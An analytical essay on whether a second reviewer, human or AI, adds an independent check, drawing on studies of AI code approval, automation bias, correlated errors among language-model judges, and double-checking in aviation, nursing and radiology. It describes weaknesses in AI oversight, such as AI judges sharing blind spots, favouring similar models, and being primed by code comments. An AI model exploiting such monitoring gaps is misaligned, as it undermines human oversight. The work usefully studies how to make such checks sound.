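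These figures can't show whether it mattered who reviewed the changes. In the made-up example, the extra 1,000 changes could all be simple ones, ten of which failed, while the original kind of change failed as often as before. The team was also changing how it produced code. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reported in July that Claude Tag, a new tool that works through the messaging service Slack, was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. If new tools or models made fewer mistakes, reverts would fall no matter who reviewed the code.

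Even if the checks produced these results, the figures don't show which checks were responsible. To isolate the reviewer's effect, the team would have to take changes of similar risk, have the author of each change check it, and have a colleague also check a randomly chosen subset.

Anthropic is also describing its own product. In November 2026 it was promoting Claude Ship, which includes the AI reviewer and the approval rules. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains how other teams can set it up. Osmani admits in *The Code Nobody Reads* to not being neutral, as someone who helps build a tool that writes code. These interests are no reason to think the figures are false, but Anthropic chose which months and measures to publish.

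### Intercom's AI approvals

Intercom, another software company, describes a similar system in *AI is approving our pull requests*. Its AI reviewer splits the job among several agents, including one that checks whether the change matches its description and others that check logic or safety. The system doesn't approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review. More than 19% of pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases now go through without a human reviewer, but the engineer who ships a change remains accountable for it and has to watch it go live.

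Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and had to revert none of those the AI approved. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 2% of such changes normally needed reverting, 100 in a row without a revert would still happen about 13% of the time.

Intercom also reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend, the part of the software that users don't see, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures don't separate changes approved by AI from those approved by people. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, but only about 19% get automatic approval, so people must still be approving most of the AI-written code. The low revert rate may therefore be due as much to human reviewers as to the AI one.

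Over nine months, Intercom's downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled. But the company was changing many other things about how it builds software, so this before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the Claude Code team's.

Incident rates also depend on which changes the AI approves. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests at Customer.io, but that means little unless we know how risky those pull requests were. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that scores each change for risk and can approve those that look safe. Across more than 535,000 changes that RADAR reviewed, the revert rate was a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was a fiftieth.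 However, Meta had picked changes that looked safe, and Adams and colleagues caution that it did not assign them at random. The lower rates suggest that RADAR is fairly good at recognising safe changes, which any system of risk tiers needs, but they don't show that an AI reviewer is as good as a person on the same change.

### When the risk estimate is wrong

The risk estimate is itself an AI output. If the classifier rates a dangerous change as harmless, the team may merge it without anyone reviewing it, which is an omission error.

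Changes that look harmless can be wrong. When Intercom tested its AI reviewer on old pull requests, the reviewer flagged a one-line change to on-screen text. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake, but the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A classifier that judged risk by the size of the change would have rated it very safe.

Adams and colleagues give an example in which the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores might include 60% of those that go on to cause incidents, leaving the other 40% among changes with lower scores. By default, Meta automatically approves human-written code only if it is among the 5% of changes with the lowest scores and passes other checks. For some automated sources with a good record, the limit is 50%.

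Fixed rules, such as always requiring a person to check billing code, also help. But they protect only the areas someone thought to list, and the people who write them can make mistakes. Anthropic warns customers that if a rule lets Claude approve a change but doesn't require a review first, Claude can approve unreviewed code.

Another reply is that a person might have missed the fault anyway. Experts at Meta examined the incidents from RADAR-reviewed changes and apparently concluded that human review would have caught none of them, though the footnote reporting this is loosely worded. They judged this after the fact and didn't test it by giving the same changes to human reviewers.

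### What reverts leave out

Teams usually revert a change only after someone notices a problem. If the shop's patch stored card numbers insecurely, the flaw might go unnoticed until a thief found it, and the patch would count as a success until then. Adams and colleagues point out that teams also fix some faults without recording an incident and revert some changes only as a precaution.

The revert rate also depends on how a team handles failures. An engineer on the Claude Code team who finds a fault can switch off the feature or write a fix without reverting the change. If the team did this more often in September than in June, its revert rate could have fallen even if the code was no better. Faults in the September changes also had less time to surface before Wang's mid-October post, which could have lowered the September rate unless the team counted reverts over the same length of time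 after each merge.

One way around this is to test reviewers on faults that a company already knows about. Osmani cites an analysis in which Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. That would be a real improvement, but the analysis covers only bugs that the checks at the time missed. It doesn't show how many of the bugs people caught would have got past the AI, which a team needs to know before it removes human reviewers. The Claude Code team's tests may have the same gap. According to paddo, the team turns past incidents into test cases and drops any change to the AI reviewer that doesn't raise its score.

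### Who still knows the code

Reading a colleague's patch also teaches the reader about the system. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani says that teams used to learn how their software fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. He also cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. Much of the rest passed on knowledge or suggested better approaches. An AI reviewer can take over the search for bugs without giving the team these other benefits.

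Assigning checks by risk could weaken the human checks that remain. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team says nobody has a complete picture of its codebase. People probably still know the billing code fairly well, because every change to it needs a human approval. The danger is greater in code that has always seemed low-risk, because when a change there is rated high-risk, the two people who have to approve it may be reading that code for the first time.

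Adams and colleagues think the loss of shared knowledge at Meta is acceptable for now, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those people usually review. They expect this could change as RADAR takes on more. In *AI in the PR review loop*, Anthropic advises people to focus on whether a change does what the team planned and whether its risk is acceptable. But it is hard to judge the risk of a change without knowing the code around it.

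Keeping a human reviewer on every patch might not preserve much understanding either. Intercom introduced AI approval partly because it feared that overloaded engineers would glance at a change and click "approve". Someone who does that learns little about the code. A company could measure the loss of understanding by planting known faults in high-risk changes each year, removing them before release, and seeing whether its reviewers catch fewer over time.

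## Whether a second person adds an independent check

A colleague who reads the developer's patch helps only by catching faults the developer missed. How many the colleague catches depends on how attentive both are and how much their blind spots overlap. The earlier example, in which each misses one fault in five, covered only the extremes, where their misses are either unrelated or identical. Most pairs probably fall in between.

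### The arithmetic of two checkers

Call the shares of faults that the two checkers miss m₁ and m₂, and the correlation between their misses ρ. If one checker's miss makes the other's no more likely, ρ is 0. If they miss exactly the same faults, ρ is 1. The share of faults that gets past both is:

m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

The product m₁·m₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the ρ term adds the overlap from shared blind spots. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

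| Each checker misses | Correlation ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 35% | 0.5 | about 24% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the colleague cuts the misses from 20% to 12%, half the improvement an independent colleague would bring. In the last row, each person relaxes because the other is also checking, and misses 35% of faults. Together they miss about 24%, more than the 20% that one attentive person misses alone.

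A second person is worth having only if each person's miss rate stays below a limit, which also depends on how correlated their misses are. The limit is about 31% of faults at ρ = 0.5 and about 45% if their misses are independent.

The formula assumes that either checker alone can stop a faulty patch. It leaves out false alarms, which become more common when two people can each block a sound patch. Researchers have mostly studied slacking in people and correlated errors in machines.

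### Two people in the cockpit

Skitka's report to NASA includes an experiment that directly compared one person with two. It used the same kind of simulated flight and fallible automated aid as the experiment described earlier. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest formed 48 two-person crews. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through two-digit multiplication problems. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

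*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared crews with students working alone and found that crews were not significantly better at avoiding either omission or commission errors. Across all conditions, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six.

If a student alone misses 1.85 of six events, and a co-pilot is just as attentive but misses events independently, the crew should miss only about 0.6. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a gap of that size, though it could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an error. So the co-pilots were not attentive, independent checkers whose warnings the pilots acted on. They may have overlooked the same events as the pilots, relied on the pilots to notice them, or been too busy with their sums, but the results don't show which.

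The pilot was the actor, so the experiment compares actors who verify alone with actors who have a second person's help. It does not test a separate verifier working without the actor. The participants were students. A companion study used professional pilots but had no solo group, so it can't show what a second pilot adds.

Training students about automation bias and the two kinds of error helped a little. They made an average of 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for students who were told only that they could verify the aid's recommendations. Telling students that they *must* verify them had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation on the screen. None of these measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because a warning about bad recommendations is of little help when the aid makes no recommendation.

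### When people think someone else is watching

Social loafing also occurs without automation. In a 1989 experiment that Skitka describes, people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone. Cymek, a psychologist, has tested whether this also happens when people monitor a machine.

*Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, reports an early experiment in which 36 people performed tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. One task was to cross-check a highly reliable automated process. Some participants were solely responsible for it, while others were told that a crewmate was monitoring the process in parallel and that both were responsible for its safety. Those who believed they had a partner made significantly fewer checks, and the team's combined total did not differ significantly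 from that of one person working alone.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek counted how many automation failures people found as well as how often they checked, because fewer checks might not matter if people skipped only the useless ones. Across two experiments, participants who had a partner and expected only a team score made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The team's combined performance was no better than one person's.

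The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose someone working alone would find 80% of the failures, a figure chosen only for illustration. Someone who finds 25% fewer would find 60% and miss 40%. If their misses were independent, two such people would together miss 16%, barely better than the 20% missed by the person working alone. With a correlation of only about 0.17 between their misses, the pair would also miss 20%.

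Cymek also found that the loss could be prevented by having participants expect feedback on their own performance. Participants with a partner then checked about as much, and found about as many failures, as people working alone, so two people together found more than one person alone. This fits the earlier accountability experiments, in which people relied less on the aid when they had to answer for accuracy. A software team could try something similar by telling each reviewer which faulty patches they had approved. Recording a name beside each approval might not have the same effect if nobody looks at the record later.

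These participants worked in parallel, whereas a code reviewer usually works after the developer and can see that the developer is satisfied with the code. The experiments make it plausible that both developer and reviewer would check less carefully, but they don't show how much less.

### Nurses checking each other

Hospitals have relied on second checks for decades, but nurses seldom check independently, so it is hard to tell from hospitals whether independent checks work. When Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines, double-checking was common, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had primed the second, and these checks brought no significant benefit.

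This is evidence against double-checking as nurses usually do it. It can't settle whether independent checks prevent errors, because there were too few independent checks to compare.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, including Westbrook's, to find out why nurses skip or weaken the second check. Interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms contributed, and sometimes no second nurse was available. Nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary. Earlier research cited in the review suggests that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A junior developer reviewing a senior's patch could likewise read it independently but still defer to the senior when deciding whether to approve it.

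Reviews have found little evidence on whether double checks prevent errors. According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2020 review by Koyama and others identified only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did it. There have been few randomised trials, and many researchers have counted a signature as a second check without asking whether the second nurse reached their own conclusion. The case for truly independent checks in nursing therefore still rests mostly on reasoning.

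In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result from two units in Rio de Janeiro. They found missed doses of antibiotics and similar drugs in 11 of 260 prescriptions that nurses had double-checked (4%) and in 27 of 192 that had not been double-checked (14%). Machado and colleagues describe this as a 30% reduction, but the rate was 70% lower.

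Part of that difference may come from record-keeping. The researchers took both the double checks and the missed doses from written records, and counted a dose as missed if nobody had ticked it off. A nurse who was careless about records could therefore have done the double check and given the dose, but appear to have done neither. The double-checked prescriptions also weren't chosen at random, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

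### Whether a second machine makes different mistakes

An AI reviewer presumably won't check less carefully because another reviewer is also checking. For two AI reviewers, it matters more whether they miss the same faults.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 language models gave to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

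The 60% measures how often two models make the same mistake when both fail. It differs from the ρ in the formula, which depends on how often they fail on the same questions. It still matters for checking, because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to accept it. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated less accurate models for this reason.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company does not remove this bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

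Newer models still share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two judges with that correlation and an 8% error rate would, by the formula, both be wrong on nearly 5% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The judges in the study erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, which is close to the formula's estimate.

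In the same study, five smaller models were right only about 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. By the formula, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on under 4% of the pairs, slightly less often than two leading models would be. However, they would disagree on about 35% of the pairs, compared with about 6% for two leading models, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement. A weak reviewer that makes different errors can be useful if a person has time to deal with many false alarms.

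More models add little independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent, but the comparison is rough because the people's own majority answer counted as the correct one.

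The evidence is mixed on whether using another company's model helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the two models with the most similar errors were Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies.

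How a team combines the verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When only one model is right, its answer loses the vote. If the team instead holds up a patch whenever any model objects, it keeps that model's warning but also has to look into the false ones.

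### Machines as reviewers

Studies of reviewing are more relevant to a team that wants a second model to check a patch, because finding a fault in finished work is different from choosing an answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers, some of them its own. The odds that it would accept a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. The researchers hid the source of each answer, so this looks like a blind spot shared by the model's answering and reviewing rather than favouritism. Giving the same model a fresh start would not remove that blind spot.

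Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%, which was not significantly more than two reviews by the stronger of the other models found. The gain may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

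*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that the effect of review depended on which model reviewed the other. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by GPT-5.5, the share that worked rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. The reviewer could rewrite the code but not run it, so it sometimes broke programs that had worked. A reviewer that could only approve or reject would not have broken them, though it might still have rejected good code.

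The models may also be poor reviewers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models judge finished code, and their verdicts were right only 53% of the time. The more lenient models accepted 77–95% of the faulty code, and the stricter ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Using a different model as the reviewer can't help much when models misjudge code this often.

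AI reviewers can also be primed, like a second nurse who hears the expected answer before checking. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), every AI reviewer approved a faulty condition in one task because a code comment and the description of the change both said it was correct. The reviewers rarely ran the code. Hiding the developer's description might make the review more independent, but it would also hide what the patch is for.

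Repeating the same kind of check catches fewer errors than adding independent checks would. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, uses a mathematical model to explain why. Errors that survive one check tend to be hard for that kind of checker to detect, so the next check is likely to miss them too. In Han's example, half of the answers are initially wrong, each check catches 70% of the errors on average, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are still wrong, about 20 times as many as with independent checks.

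Han recommends changing the kind of model or the evidence it uses instead of adding more checks. Cuadron and Gupta's results support using different evidence. They gave AI agents series of 20 coding requests, each starting from the code the previous one left. When an agent's code failed hidden tests, the agent received a failure message and could try one repair. The share of series that the agents completed rose from 51% to 59%, even though the message did not explain what was wrong. The tests provided evidence about the code's behavior that the agents had missed.

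The same reasoning may favour pairing the actor with a separate verifier. A developer who knows the customers and a specialist who knows security should miss fewer of the same problems than two colleagues who have read only the patch. This is an inference, since none of the experiments with crews, monitors or nurses measured the correlation between the misses of two people with different information.

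## Time pressure and the division of checking time

A second checker takes up time. If a team can spend only ten minutes checking a patch, the developer and a colleague have to share those minutes, and the team may get two rushed checks instead of one careful one. Checking time is often short because agents write so much code, doctors have other patients to see, or raters work under time limits. It therefore matters how much worse people check when they hurry, and whether they rely more on the AI.

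### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this on 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely, because some genetic tests can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. They usually estimate by eye, since counting takes too long.

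Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made errors of varying size on the rest.

The AI cut the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also counted mistakes, which they defined as estimates on the wrong side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone made a mistake after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, the expert corrected a mistake after seeing a correct AI estimate.

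The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate must have been higher among estimates made with wrong advice. But people's estimates by eye vary from one day to the next, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 might have changed to a wrong answer even without it.

There were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure made no difference to the rate. But the errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. They may be right, but errors varied widely within each group of 19, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

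### How far people move towards advice

The evidence on reliance is somewhat stronger. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. A negative score means the person moved away from the advice.

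Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining gap between the final estimate and the advice, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

One weakness of the variant is that it ignores whether the expert moved toward the AI's estimate or away from it. A pathologist who went from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, would score 0.25 instead of −0.5. If estimates vary more under time pressure, some of the increase could be noise. The researchers also ran a regression that does account for direction, predicting each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate was again higher under time pressure (0.48 compared with 0.41). But an expert who ignored the AI would still tend to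 give a final estimate near the AI's whenever both were close to the truth, so neither number measures only the AI's influence.

Time pressure did not make every bias worse. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of the same experiment, reports that experts relied more on the AI when it agreed with their own earlier mistake, but that time pressure weakened this tendency.

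A countdown on each image also differs from the time pressure pathologists usually face, which comes from having many samples to get through. They can hurry over an easy sample to spend longer on a hard one.

### Why other experiments disagree

Earlier studies conflict over whether people rely more on automation when they are short of time. *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice, Hughes and colleagues, 2008) found that they do. In a follow-up, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. But Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey as finding less reliance in time-critical situations.

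An earlier experiment, reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), suggests why the results differ. In it, 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Some had ten seconds per bag and others five. For half of the bags, they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. The five-second group made more mistakes but showed no sign of depending more on the aid.

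Rieger and colleagues point out that the Rice studies set much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and the aid was only moderately reliable. Participants were correct about 88% of the time without it and 86% with it, so they had little to gain by relying on it.

*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, by Rieger and Manzey, later tested a highly reliable aid and found results more like Rice's. People searched simulated medical images for target letters. They searched less when hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed it without checking thoroughly. Time pressure hurt only those who worked without the aid, but people with the aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

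*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports the same effect in a newer experiment. In it, 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and said whether they showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. They changed it on 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look, partly because they made more mistakes after a shorter look and so disagreed with the system more often.

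It is less clear whether time pressure made people accept more of the system's errors. On the trials where the system was wrong, seeing its verdict cut people's accuracy by 44% with two seconds of viewing time, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

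The timing of the advice also matters. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people follow a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The AI's suggestion was wrong or second-best 40% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion straight away, while others had to give their own answer first.

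In the first experiment, 159 people worked both with and without a timer. The timer did not significantly increase how often they accepted bad suggestions, but people who had worked against it kept up much the same pace after it was gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare. So in a second experiment, each of 316 people worked either with a timer throughout or without one. Among those who saw the suggestion straight away, the timer significantly increased acceptance of bad suggestions. Under the timer, this group also accepted more of them than people who had answered before seeing the suggestion.

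Answering first takes longer, though. In the first experiment, hurried participants who answered before seeing the suggestion spent an average of 56 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 39 seconds for those who saw it immediately.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people followed the AI more when they had longer to make their final decision, which seems to contradict the findings above. But their participants had already given an initial answer and tended to stick to it. Perhaps people rely on the AI when they have too little time to examine the problem, but keep their initial answer when they have too little time to reconsider it. That would reconcile many of these results, but it is a guess.

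If it is right, a rushed colleague who opens a patch for the first time is in the more dangerous position, because they have no view of their own yet and the agent's confident explanation is in front of them. Reading the code before the explanation might help, but it would take some of the few minutes they have.

### Dividing ten minutes

None of these experiments divided a fixed amount of time between two people. A made-up example can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose that the share of faults a person misses after t minutes of checking is:

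0.1 + 0.9·e^(−0.2t)

The 0.1 is a blind spot, the one fault in ten that this person would never find, however long they looked. Each minute, they find about 18% of the other faults still left.

A developer who checks for ten minutes misses 22% of the faults. If the developer and a colleague check for five minutes each, each misses 43%. If they miss faults independently, about 19% (0.431 × 0.431) get past both, so dividing the time helps slightly.

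But the colleague has to find out what the patch is for. If this takes two of their five minutes, they have three left to look for faults and miss 59% of them. About 26% of the faults then get past both people, and the developer would have done better alone. In this example, dividing the time stops being worthwhile once the colleague needs much more than a minute to understand the patch's purpose.

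Splitting the time helps only because the developer and the colleague have different blind spots. If both were blind to the same tenth of the faults, five minutes each would leave 22% of the faults undetected, the same as ten minutes from one person.

Giving the whole check to the colleague works even worse. They spend two minutes getting up to speed, which leaves eight for checking, and they miss 28% of errors. To match the developer's 22%, they would need a blind spot of about 2.5% instead of 10%.

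The result depends a good deal on the total checking time. The table uses the same formula, with independent blind spots and the time split equally between the two people.

| Total time | One person misses | Two people miss, no reading in | Two people miss, two minutes' reading in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 50% | 49% | 70% |
| 10 minutes | 22% | 19% | 26% |
| 20 minutes | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| 40 minutes | 10% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

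After forty minutes of checking, one person has found almost everything they ever will, but a colleague can find most of what is left. If there are only four minutes in total, the colleague spends their whole share learning the material and contributes nothing. A team in a hurry should therefore be less willing to divide the checking than a team with time to spare, unless it can get the colleague familiar with the material very quickly.

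Notes from the developer can make the colleague's check quicker, but they may also prime the colleague. The formula does not include this risk, social loafing, or false alarms.

### How much a few more minutes buy

No study found so far fits such a curve to data from real reviewers. A few experiments have measured accuracy at more than one time limit, and they suggest the curve varies a lot between tasks.

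In the luggage experiment, people found about 94% of the weapons when they had ten seconds and 84% when they had five. If two people with five seconds each missed weapons independently, under 3% would get past both, compared with about 6% for one person with ten seconds. A correlation of about 0.25 between their misses would eliminate that advantage, by the formula for two checkers. If either person could stop a bag, the pair would also stop more than twice as many harmless bags as one person with ten seconds, assuming independent false alarms. This is close to the best case for dividing the time, because a checker needs almost no time to get familiar with an X-ray of a bag before judging it.

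Extra time made less difference to face matching. Before they saw the system's verdict, participants in Hua and colleagues' study were right about 63% of the time after a two-second look and 68% after ten seconds. Halving each person's time would reduce accuracy only slightly here, which mildly supports the EU's rule that two people must confirm a face match. A second person would help only if the two tended to misjudge different faces.

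Clinical reasoning may be much more sensitive to time. In *The PERFORM Study*, medical residents working without AI help answered 73.2% of questions about obstetrics and gynaecology cases correctly when they had no time limit, and 49.6% when they had one. A second doctor who has only a few minutes could easily spend them learning the patient's history and have too little time left to reason as accurately as the first doctor.

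The numbers are missing for code, but a team could collect them by testing developers and their colleagues on planted faults and recording, to the minute, when each person finds each fault. The times would show how quickly each person improves and how long the colleagues take to get to know the code. The faults that both people in a pair missed would show how far their blind spots overlap. Separate checking is worthwhile when the overlap is small and colleagues need little time to get to know the code.

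## Clinical decision support: the treating clinician and the second reader

A doctor who gets a diagnosis from software, like the developer with the agent's patch, usually decides whether to use it without anyone else checking it first. Medicine also has a well-established form of separate verification in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists often read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Researchers have tested AI in both arrangements, often in randomised experiments, so the evidence is better than the before-and-after figures from software companies. But none of these experiments gave the same AI output both to doctors who would act on it and to doctors who would only check it.

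### Wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
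|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got the rating wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the table doesn't show how much of the drop the suggestions caused, because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI.

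*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that does have that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans, once with an AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing unusual in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times. So false alarms can mislead a doctor who would otherwise have been right, and experience may protect against them, although nine readers are too few to say how well.

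These are commission errors. For omission errors, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the share of cancers that a typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers were less likely to look at the cancer and spent less time on it when they did. A rule like the FDA's, that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation, helps little here because there is no recommendation to review.

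Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that making sure users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Some of the experiments on students support this, but imposing accountability on professional pilots made no clear difference, and radiologists may be more like the pilots.

### Doctors trained to question AI

Training is another possible remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from the language model GPT-4o. One group received the advice unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

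Blinded graders gave the doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a gap of 18.3 points after adjustment.

These averages include the three cases on which both groups had sound advice. If the errors did no harm there, the gap on the three cases with flawed advice would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice. If the flawed advice had no effect on the others, it lowered the scores of the doctors who read it by about 40 points on those cases. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the effect of a wrong answer on a trained doctor who reads it can be much larger than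 the headline figure.

However, the trial had no group without AI. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis alone could get it right in the first group because the model supplied it, but would miss it in the second group even if they ignored the flawed advice completely. Part of the gap therefore comes from losing good advice, and only the rest comes from automation bias.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctor could not see the suggestions in a random selection of consultations. This let the researchers count how often doctors reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

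When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. If these estimates are about right, in roughly 70% of the cases where doctors appeared to follow the AI, they would have given the same wrong answer anyway because it was plausible to them too. The difference was not statistically significant, and seeing the suggestion may have had no effect or a considerably larger one than estimated.

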